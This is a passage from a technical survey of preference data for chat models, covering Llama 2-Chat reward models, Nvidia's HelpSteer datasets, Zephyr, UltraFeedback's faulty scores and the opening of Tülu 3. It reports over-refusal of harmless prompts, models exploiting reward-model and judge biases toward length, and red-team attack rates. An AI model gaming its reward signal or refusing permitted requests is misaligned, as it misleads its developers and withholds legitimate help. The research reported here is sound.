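|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 234 |

The batches grew as more contractors joined and became faster at the work. Meta asked for simple prompts first and harder ones later. As the model improved, contractors more often rated the difference between two answers as negligible, so the average comparison in a late batch was probably less informative than one in an early batch.

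Meta then trained reward models on the comparisons. It started them from checkpoints of the chat model, so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model that knew less than the chat model might give high scores to invented facts. The loss for one pair was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The margin $m$ is 0 when the contractor saw a negligible difference between the answers and largest when the difference was significant, so the loss pushes the two scores further apart for bigger differences. In one test the margin raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

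On new helpfulness comparisons, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with the contractor 63.2% of the time, against 58.6% for GPT-4 and 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy depended on how much the two responses differed, from 54.7% when the difference was negligible to 80.7% when it was significant. Accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped collecting it.

### Why reward models go stale

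A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training comparisons. Suppose an early chat model writes curt answers, and contractors nearly always prefer the longer of two. A reward model trained on those pairs will learn to reward length. If the chat model later becomes long-winded, the reward model will keep favouring length, because its data contain no answer that was rejected for being too long. Training the chat model against this reward model makes the error worse, since it raises the probability of any high-scoring answer, including those whose scores are too high.

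Touvron and colleagues warned that accuracy can fall quickly in this way, so before each new round of tuning they collected comparisons of answers from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat. During the next round of labelling, they also sampled from both the old and new versions to compare them directly at no extra cost. They also scored the model with a second reward model, trained on public preference data, and found no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging.

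Meta mixed its fresh comparisons with older ones from a public pool of about 1.5 million, nearly all of which compared answers that Llama 2-Chat had not written. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from the public data and kept it, hoping that its variety would make the reward model harder to exploit.

### Combining helpfulness and safety

Detailed instructions for making a bomb would be helpful to the person who asked, but unsafe. Meta therefore trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model agreed with contractors on only 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons, so it could not have done both jobs. During reinforcement learning, a simple rule decided which score to use:

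$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness. If its safety score is 0.6, its reward is 0.9, but if its safety score is 0.1, its reward is 0.1. Averaging the two scores would have let high helpfulness offset low safety. Meta then rescaled the reward and subtracted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

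On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The tags on risky prompts gave further protection, because the safety score always applied to those prompts.

### Gains over five rounds

Meta produced five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat by reinforcement learning. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, in which the chat model generates several answers to a prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. Meta then added PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model as it generates answers. Only the 70B model generated candidates for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on the best of these, so they learned partly by distillation from the 70B model.

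The third version trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by also training on the best answers from all earlier versions. A model that trains on its own output can evidently lose a skill if the newest samples don't include it.

Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. But Meta had trained the chat model to score well on those same reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters found the two about equally helpful over about 4,000 prompts, with the 70B model winning 36% of comparisons, tying 31.5% and losing the rest. These prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks, where the base model was weaker. On the HumanEval programming test, Llama 2 70B scored 29.9 before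 fine-tuning, while GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, scored 48.1.

The safety gains were larger. The share of toxic outputs on the ToxiGen test fell from 24.6% for the 70B base model to 0.01% for the chat model, and the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 50% to 64%. Testers attacking the 7B model at first found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that drew an answer violating the safety guidelines, but only 0.45 after several rounds of attacks and retraining.

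Touvron and colleagues trained six variants of Llama 2-Chat on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. More safety data improved the safety score without lowering the average helpfulness score, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, and a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

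### HelpSteer2 and the choice of reusable data

Meta described its comparisons but did not release them. Other developers could use older public datasets labelled by humans, or newer ones labelled by GPT-4, such as UltraFeedback. The newer datasets were a legal risk for companies because OpenAI banned using its outputs to develop competing models, a restriction that had also applied to Alpaca. Nvidia built an alternative, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), and released it under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows commercial use.

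Licensing affected the choice of text at every step. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, which Vicuna's developers had also used, but Nvidia kept only the users' messages and discarded ChatGPT's replies. In conversations with several turns, it replaced those replies with new ones from an in-house model, which it had trained on two human-labelled datasets with permissive licences. Nvidia's own Nemotron models wrote 86% of the answers that contractors rated, the open-weight model Mixtral wrote 8% and people wrote 6%.

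Nvidia also removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because the roughly 1,000 contractors who would judge the prompts were English speakers in the United States without programming expertise. It sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts.

At least three contractors rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Early agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer instructions and stricter checks raised it to 0.706, and removing disputed samples raised it to 0.791. The higher figures are partly due to selection, since Nvidia kept only the three ratings that agreed best. In all, it discarded about half of the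 ratings.

This care seems to have helped. Wang's group trained the Llama 3 70B base model as a reward model on each of four human-labelled datasets. They tested each version on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant, labelled by volunteers | 79.1% |
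| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | 73.9% |
| The original HelpSteer, one rater per answer | 66.1% |

HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 pairs, about fifteen times as many as HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's answers also came from stronger models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of careful labelling from the effect of better answers.

Wang and colleagues also built chat models from the Llama 3 70B base. After SFT on 100,000 conversations, 93% of them written by models, the model scored 7.96 on MT-Bench. Further training with HelpSteer2's human ratings or its reward model raised this to between 8.04 and 8.28, depending on the method. Meta's own chat version scored 8.16. SFT on crowd-written Open Assistant conversations instead gave a score of only 6.75, which the reward model raised to 7.44. Switching the SFT data from crowd-written to mostly model-written text improved the score more than human ratings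 did with either SFT dataset. DPO raised the TruthfulQA score from 60 to 63, while PPO lowered it to 56.

### From ratings to Nemotron 70B

Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is clearly preferable. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) therefore had contractors compare the two answers in each HelpSteer2 pair directly. The scale ran from −3 to 3 with no zero, so contractors had to prefer one answer unless neither was valid. Several contractors judged each pair, and Nvidia dropped the pairs on which they disagreed strongly or had no preference on average, leaving 7,118 pairs.

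The guidelines ranked following instructions first and correctness second, ahead of formatting and clarity. Contractors were to prefer an answer that challenged a false premise, or one that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. If two answers were otherwise equal, they were to choose the shorter one.

Contractors also explained each choice in writing, usually in about four sentences. According to a language model that classified these explanations, contractors mentioned correctness in 61% of them, stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in 6%, and agreement with the user in 1.4%. This suggests that the contractors followed the guidelines, though people don't always notice when a pleasant tone has swayed them. The explanations did not make the reward model more accurate. A model trained to write an explanation before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench,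 while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%.

Reward models that assign each answer a score did better. For these, Nvidia moved the strength of the preference outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the chosen answer was rated slightly better, better or much better. For a pair with $m = 3$ whose chosen answer scores one point higher, Meta's type of loss is 2.13, a heavy penalty for a correct ranking, while Nvidia's is 0.94. If the chosen answer scores three points lower instead, the losses are 6.00 and 9.15, so Nvidia's version puts more of its penalty on serious mistakes. The reward model trained with Nvidia's version scored 92.7% on RewardBench, against 91.5% with the margin version. Starting from a model trained on the earlier helpfulness ratings and extrapolating the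 change in its weights raised the score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

The group then used this reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. Llama wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured each answer that scored above the average of the other three. The reward model was scoring Llama's own answers, although it had learned from human labels on other models' answers.

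| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| After DPO on the human-labelled pairs | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| After PPO with the reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| After REINFORCE (Nemotron 70B) | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4o | 8.74 | 57.5 | 79.3 | 1,752 |

Arena Hard has 500 difficult prompts from real users, more than half of them about programming, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. DPO, which trained directly on the other models' answers, did worst of the three methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard. This is consistent with on-policy data being better, but PPO also trained on Llama's own answers and gained far less than REINFORCE. Wang and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's advantage over PPO to its steadier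 estimate of how good an answer is.

The chat scores changed much more than the scores on tests with fixed answers. MMLU went from 82.2 to 82.4 and GSM8K from 91.6 to 90.9. HumanEval rose from 80.5 to 83.5, or five more of its 164 problems. Nemotron 70B therefore kept its knowledge and skills, but there is little evidence that it gained any. The 29-point rise on Arena Hard, a test made up largely of programming questions, mostly shows that the judge preferred Nemotron 70B's answers.

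Those answers were 27% longer than before. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length and still showed a large gain, so length can't explain all of the improvement. The group acknowledged that all three tests used versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which was probably weaker than the best models it was judging. In one example, Nemotron 70B correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" by listing the letters, while Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o both answered two. A fuller style can sometimes help a model find the right answer, though one well-known puzzle is weak evidence of this.

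### HelpSteer3 and the bias towards length

The next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), covered areas that HelpSteer2 had left out. Of its 40,476 comparisons, 22% concerned programming, 20% languages other than English and 12% science and mathematics. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Science raters needed a relevant degree, programming raters needed work experience and multilingual raters had to be fluent. Raters could search the web but could not use language models. Nvidia again chose models whose licences allowed commercial use to write the answers. It used 17 models and signed a contract with the French company Mistral to include two of them.

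The group also replaced RewardBench, where the best models now scored above 95% and formatting revealed the better answer in some pairs. The reward model behind Nemotron 70B scored 94.1% on RewardBench but 70.7% on a harder test, RM-Bench. When the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the model chose correctly only 48% of the time, slightly below chance. It still favored length and formatting despite the careful guidelines.

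HelpSteer3 reduced this problem but did not remove it. One reward model was trained on the English comparisons and another on the multilingual ones. When both answers were concise, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the correct one concise, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. The cause of this gap is uncertain, because different companies recruited the raters for the two sets, the English raters gave stronger preferences, and the prompts also differed.

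The English reward model nevertheless produced the better chat scores. Training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with it raised Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. If GPT-4 also favours long answers, a reward model with the same bias has an advantage on such tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the English model also identified correct answers more often (73.7% against 69.4%) on JudgeBench, another test of judging.

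Expert labels can also reflect a different standard from the one a test measures. A reward model trained only on the programming comparisons scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems. Nvidia had told raters to value comments and good coding style as well as correctness, but JudgeBench measures only whether the code works. Wang and colleagues suggest that such data would work best alongside data that checks correctness.

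Some newer human datasets focus on a single kind of judgment. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects people's opinions on how models that carry out tasks for users should handle private information. Two to six people judged the answers to each training prompt. One version of the method gives these judgments to an LLM judge scoring a new answer to the same prompt. The other version trains a reward model on all the judgments.

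### Human and AI labels compared

Studies comparing human and language-model labellers suggest that they make different errors. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of preference pairs. Humans and models agreed about as often, and in one case on 90% of pairs, while models agreed with one another on more than 90%. *TaP* presents this as evidence that model labels reliably reflect human preferences. But models with similar training may agree only because they share a bias, as Lambert's rule of thumb about labels would suggest.

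Nvidia's results give some evidence of that bias. The Nemotron 70B reward model had a close rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, the two scored within 2.2 points of each other wherever people had decided the correct answer, but Skywork led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided it. Skywork had probably learned GPT-4's preferences, so it looked better on questions labelled by GPT-4 than on those labelled by people.

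People are also less affected than AI judges by the order in which they see the answers. HelpSteer2's raters preferred the second answer 5 percentage points more often than the first, and some of that gap may be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Wang's group cites position bias of 25% to 75% when GPT-4 or Claude is the judge.

Combining the two can work better than either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares four ways of labelling preference pairs on two measures:

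| Who labelled | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with adaptive retrieval | 93% | 84% |

Human curation improved the model's labels by 12 and 14 points on the two measures. People working without the model nearly matched this combination on the second measure but were clearly behind on the first. Even trained annotators struggled with some pairs, because the better answer depended on taste or on context missing from the prompt.

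Human labels are noisiest when raters don't know the subject or don't pay attention. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes having the people who wrote the prompts judge the answers, since they may understand a specialised question better than a hired rater. But nobody supervises these users, and some will click at random. To identify them, the paper proposes showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model and tracking their choices. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often than careless ones, who will pick each model about half the time.

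Cost is the main argument for AI labels. At the prices Lambert gives, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost $1.4 million to $14 million with human judges and under $15,000 with an LLM judge. HelpSteer3 is much smaller, but it kept three judgments for each of its 40,476 pairs. At Lambert's prices for human judges, those would have cost at least $120,000, and specialists usually charge more.

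## Zephyr: preferences written and judged by other models

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released a 7-billion-parameter chat model called Zephyr. The team took both the example answers and the preferences from other language models instead of hiring people to write or judge answers (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). They started from Mistral 7B, a base model that matched much larger Llama models on many tests. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

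| Stage of Zephyr | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat, about 200,000 dialogues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nobody, though filters removed most of the set |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, about 64,000 prompts | Taken from existing datasets | Four models for each prompt, from a larger pool | GPT-4 |

### From UltraChat to DPO

UltraChat is a set of 1.47 million dialogues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both sides. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced the set, which was designed to cover the breadth of what a person might ask an assistant. Hugging Face first trained Mistral 7B on all of it. The resulting model misused capital letters and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked about cleaning a car. The team traced both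 habits to the data, so they corrected the capitals in about 5% of the dialogues and filtered out the unhelpful replies, which left about a seventh of the original set.

The preferences came from *UltraFeedback* (2023). According to its Hugging Face page, the dataset took its prompts from several sources, including UltraChat and the ShareGPT conversations used for Vicuna. Four models answered each prompt. In one record, they were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B Chat, MPT 30B Chat and Vicuna 33B. GPT-4 then rated every answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, producing more than a million judgments.

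To turn ratings into pairs, Tunstall and colleagues chose the answer with the highest mean score and rejected one of the other three at random. They picked at random, rather than always rejecting the worst answer, because they wanted variety and pairs that were harder to tell apart. But random selection can also pair answers with close scores, such as 4.5 and 4.25, and a small error by GPT-4 could then reverse the label.

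DPO then trained the model on these pairs with $\beta = 0.1$, using the SFT model as the frozen reference. Zephyr generated no answers during this training, so all its preference data was off-policy. After one pass, the model had strongly overfitted and ranked the training pairs perfectly, but two more passes still improved its chat scores. Longer DPO training hurt performance only when SFT had lasted more than one pass.

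### Zephyr against Llama 2-Chat

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.84 | – | 55.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.3 | – |

Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench with a tenth of the parameters and none of Meta's 1.4 million human comparisons. On AlpacaEval it was about two points behind, within the margin of error. It was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and programming, and Llama 2-Chat scored clearly higher on MMLU, which tests knowledge.

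This comparison alone says little about AI feedback, because the two models also had different base models. Mistral's own chat version of the same base had already matched Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench. A better test is the team's ablation, a set of runs that leave out or replace one stage at a time:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
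| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| The same, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO without SFT failed badly. In one sample, the model answered a question about overtaking a runner and then kept printing empty markers for the system, user and assistant turns. It had not learned the chat template. This is likely because DPO trains the model only on the difference between two answers. When both answers use the same format, the model can't learn the format from comparing them, so it has to learn it from SFT first.

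After SFT, one pass of DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 and the AlpacaEval score by 0.4 points, but the AlpacaEval gain is smaller than the measurement error. The final model, trained with three passes, scored 0.70 higher on MT-Bench and 5 points higher on AlpacaEval than SFT alone. Training the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores, so the gains from DPO depended on the preference pairs, not just the chosen answers.

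An example the team picked to show how well DPO worked also shows its limits. The models were asked for the total investment of a startup that invests $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next. The SFT model answered $16,000, while the DPO model set out the two amounts and correctly answered $12,000. When asked a follow-up question about only the third year, the DPO model gave the right amount, $2,000, but also gave a three-year total of $12,000 instead of $14,000.

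Zephyr's developers did not set out to make it safe. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* reports that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. It also warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text on request. When the developers asked for a scam text message, both the SFT and DPO versions wrote one, though the DPO version added a disclaimer. Llama 2-Chat was trained on a large set of safety comparisons, so it differs from Zephyr in more than the source of its labels.

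### Faulty scores in UltraFeedback

Soon after Zephyr's release, Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by score and read the highest-scoring answers. GPT-4 had rated each answer on the four aspects, written a critique of it, and given it an overall score. In hundreds of cases the critique was scathing but the overall score was the maximum, 10. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

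An error in one dataset had thus reached the training data of another developer's model, though accounts of how it got there differ slightly. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they ranked answers by mean score, whereas Argilla found that Zephyr's pairs relied on the overall score attached to the critique. If Argilla is right, an answer that GPT-4 had rated very poorly could be selected as the preferred one, because no other answer could score higher than its mistaken 10. DPO would then have made Zephyr more likely to write such answers.

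Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four aspect ratings, and the chosen answer changed in about half of them. It then trained a new model, Notus, from Zephyr's SFT version using Zephyr's recipe, so only the preference data differed. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the Zephyr team also ran its own experiment to check the new pairing method.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
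|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| MMLU | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.7 | 15.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.5 | 54.4 |

Replacing half of the chosen answers made little difference. Notus gained about two points each on knowledge and arithmetic, and its chat scores changed by less than the margin of error. Replacing a chosen answer does not necessarily reverse a label, and when two of the four answers are nearly equally good, swapping one for the other hardly changes what the model learns.

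The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the bug. Two thousand faulty examples could account for only about 3% of the pairs, so most of the changes must have come from switching to a different kind of score. Such switches can have a large effect. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same answers in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges. Argilla left open whether the critique scores, once corrected, would work better than the ratings.

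Researchers at Ai2 found that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, so Zephyr and Notus had both trained on some of the test's questions. Zephyr's 12-point lead over Llama 2-Chat 70B on TruthfulQA is therefore unreliable, as is its lead over Notus.

### What LLM judges favour

Even correctly recorded scores reflect the known biases of LLM judges. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists biases related to a response's position, its length and whether the judge wrote it. Formatting also biases judges.

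A judge's bias toward the first or second answer does the least lasting damage, because the student writes one answer at a time and can't learn to exploit the order. Developers can also counter this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The student can still learn the judge's preferences about length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing, since these are properties of the text.

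DPO can turn a mild leaning into a strong habit. Suppose a judge sees many pairs of equally good answers and picks the longer one 60% of the time. The DPO loss for such pairs is lowest when the model's implied preference also equals 60%, which requires

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{long}} \mid x)\,/\,\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{short}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{long}} \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{short}} \mid x)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

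With Zephyr's $\beta$ of 0.1, the right-hand side is $1.5^{10}$, so the ratio of the long answer's probability to the short one's grows by a factor of about 58. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution exactly, but it shifts the ratio in the same direction. If careless human judges split such pairs evenly, the right-hand side would be 1 and the ratio wouldn't change.

These leanings could have affected Zephyr's results twice, because GPT-4 scored its training pairs and also graded its answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

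GPT-4's scores still contain a good deal of information about what people like. *UltraFeedback* describes several steps taken to reduce bias in them. A reward model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset alone agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four test sets, over 6 percentage points better than earlier open reward models.

Some newer methods give the judge a larger role. In Cayir and colleagues' procedure, a single model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, rewrites an existing answer and then judges whether the new version is better. It repeats this up to ten times, stopping if it judges the older version better. Without the judging step, the answers kept getting longer. The researchers addressed length and position bias in the usual ways, by penalising long answers and swapping the order of the two versions. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten answers. GPT-4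 preferred this model to a copy trained on the original answers in 70% of comparisons.

The gains looked smaller when the result did not depend on a judge's preferences. The researchers marked an acronym-finding task for accuracy, and the procedure scored 81.2%, compared with 74.8% for answers written in one attempt. On three sets of open-ended questions, GPT-4 preferred the refined answers 85% to 89% of the time. The contrast is only suggestive, because accuracy gains and win rates are different measures.

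### How much of the gain comes from AI feedback?

Zephyr's SFT answers came from GPT-3.5 and its preference labels from GPT-4, a much stronger model. Many other open recipes of the time had the same mismatch. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether preference training was only making up for the weak model used to write the SFT answers. Sharma and two of his co-authors had helped develop DPO, so they were not hostile to the method.

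They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, with GPT-3.5's answers, and had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. For Llama 7B, SFT on a tenth of the prompts had worked nearly as well as SFT on all of them, so the runs with AI feedback used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO.

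| SFT answers | Preference stage | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Starting point for the comparison |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 judges pairs for the other 90% | Clearly higher, by over 10 points in several cases |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-4 feedback on a GPT-3.5 start, or better, for every base model |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 judges pairs for the other 90% | Little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's answers |

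The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both writer and judge. AI feedback helped a lot after SFT on a weaker model's answers, but hardly at all when the judge had also written the SFT answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers had probably overestimated AI feedback, and recommended regularly updating SFT datasets with answers from newer models.

The experiment was set up to favour feedback. Each pair contained one answer from the SFT teacher and one from the student, because this worked better than two answers from the student. The same model, with the same instructions, judged both the training pairs and the final test. Under those conditions, a method that trains directly on the judge's preferences should have had an advantage.

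A small simulation suggests why it did not. It had 100 possible actions, ranked by their true value. A strong teacher mostly chose actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student around the 40th. Copying the teacher gave a higher average reward than training on preferences between the student's own actions. Preference training only rescales the student's existing probabilities, and the judge only compares actions the student tries, so the student cannot learn an action it never tries. In the main experiment, the better answer in each pair likewise came from GPT-3.5 or the student, however well GPT-4 could judge.

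Llama 7B was an exception, because it gained little from GPT-4's feedback even after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. To find out whether its poor answers were to blame, the researchers exchanged its preference pairs with Mistral 7B's:

| Model in training | With Llama 7B's pairs | With Mistral 7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

These are AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The choice of base model mattered far more here than which model generated the answers in the pairs. Mistral did nearly as well with Llama's pairs as with its own, while Llama improved little with Mistral's pairs.

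Sharma and colleagues also tried PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and it raised Mistral's win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They suspected that PPO would have done better with more compute, since they had only enough for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to frozen weights. The PPO result is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning with AI feedback in general.

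A more serious weakness is that the study measured success with AlpacaEval alone. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, a model trained on tens of thousands of GPT-4's answers will benefit most. The repeat has the same flaw because it used Claude as both writer and judge. Human raters, or a judge from a third company, could have tested how much of the SFT result came from resemblance.

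Zephyr's ablation also seems to count against Sharma's argument, since further SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers made the model worse. But those were the answers GPT-4 rated highest among four models' answers to each prompt, and many of the models that wrote them, such as Llama 2 70B Chat, were weaker than GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues did not try SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the UltraChat prompts, which is the comparison needed to test Sharma's argument.

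*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that reinforcement learning with AI preferences performed about as well as with human ones in summarisation and in helpful and harmless dialogue. This doesn't contradict Sharma's result, because the paper compares AI and human judges and doesn't address whether the stronger model should have written the SFT answers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) questions the assumption that a judge must be very capable. It trains a weak model on some labelled pairs, uses it to label many more, and argues that top models' greater abilities need not produce much better feedback.

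Sharma and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback. Meta had found that people compare answers more easily than they write good ones. A language model, however, may need more computation to judge a pair than to write one answer, because it has to read the prompt and two full answers. Sharma and colleagues also thought that AI feedback could work well if the pairs included better answers, and that it might be a cheap way to train for safety.

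### Audits of public preference datasets

UltraFeedback's bug was a recording error that a careful reader could spot. Other problems come from the rules that turn several judgments into one label. Argilla found a preference dataset that assumed GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's answer was always better, and used a language model to judge the pairs.

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 audit, examines how the binarized version of UltraFeedback combines four ratings, none of which measures safety, into a single preference. If a prompt asks for something dangerous, a refusal might score 5 for honesty and truthfulness but 1 for helpfulness and instruction-following, an average of 3. An answer that complies might score 4 on the first two and 5 on the last two, an average of 4.5, and be labeled the preferred answer. The audit rescored 500 random examples to test whether the labels reflect a universal idea of quality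 or one particular way of resolving such conflicts. The question matters beyond Zephyr because Ai2's Tülu 3 was also trained on UltraFeedback. Later work on weak teachers used the dataset too, after filtering out the stronger models' answers.

Researchers still train on the binarized set. *PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a version of DPO for noisy and ambiguous labels, and its main experiments used the set with the labels as supplied. In controlled tests, the researchers also randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 5% to 30% of pairs. Random swaps poorly imitate the biases of an LLM judge, because those biases push many labels in the same direction.

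Another proposal, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), would make labels easier to check by replacing the judge with written rules. A language model assigns attributes to the material, and the rules derive the preferred answer from those attributes. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, confirms that two rules with opposite verdicts can never apply to the same case. It also lists every combination of attributes that no rule covers. Each label comes with a record of how the rules produced it, so an auditor who finds a bad label can tell whether a rule or an attribute was wrong. The language model can still misread a prompt, so the researchers compared its attributes with the majority choices of human raters. They also compared training a model on labels from the rules with training it on labels from the same language model acting directly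 as a judge. They describe both evaluations as exploratory.

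## Tülu 3: mixing the model's own answers with those of other models

Zephyr's preference pairs contained none of Zephyr's own answers. For Tülu 3, a family of chat models released in November 2024, Ai2 combined answers from the model in training with answers from a pool of 22 other models. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published the data, the code and many of the experiments behind its choices. In the launch post, *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert wrote that anyone could now bring a Llama 3.1 model up to the level of the original GPT-4 on the tasks they cared about.

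| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, about 940,000 examples | Chatbot users, volunteers, dataset builders and language models | People and other models, largely GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Nobody, though Ai2 filtered the answers |
| DPO, 271,409 pairs | Mostly the same sources | 22 models and Tülu's own SFT version | GPT-4o |
| RLVR, about 30,000 problems | Mostly builders of public datasets | The model in training | A program |

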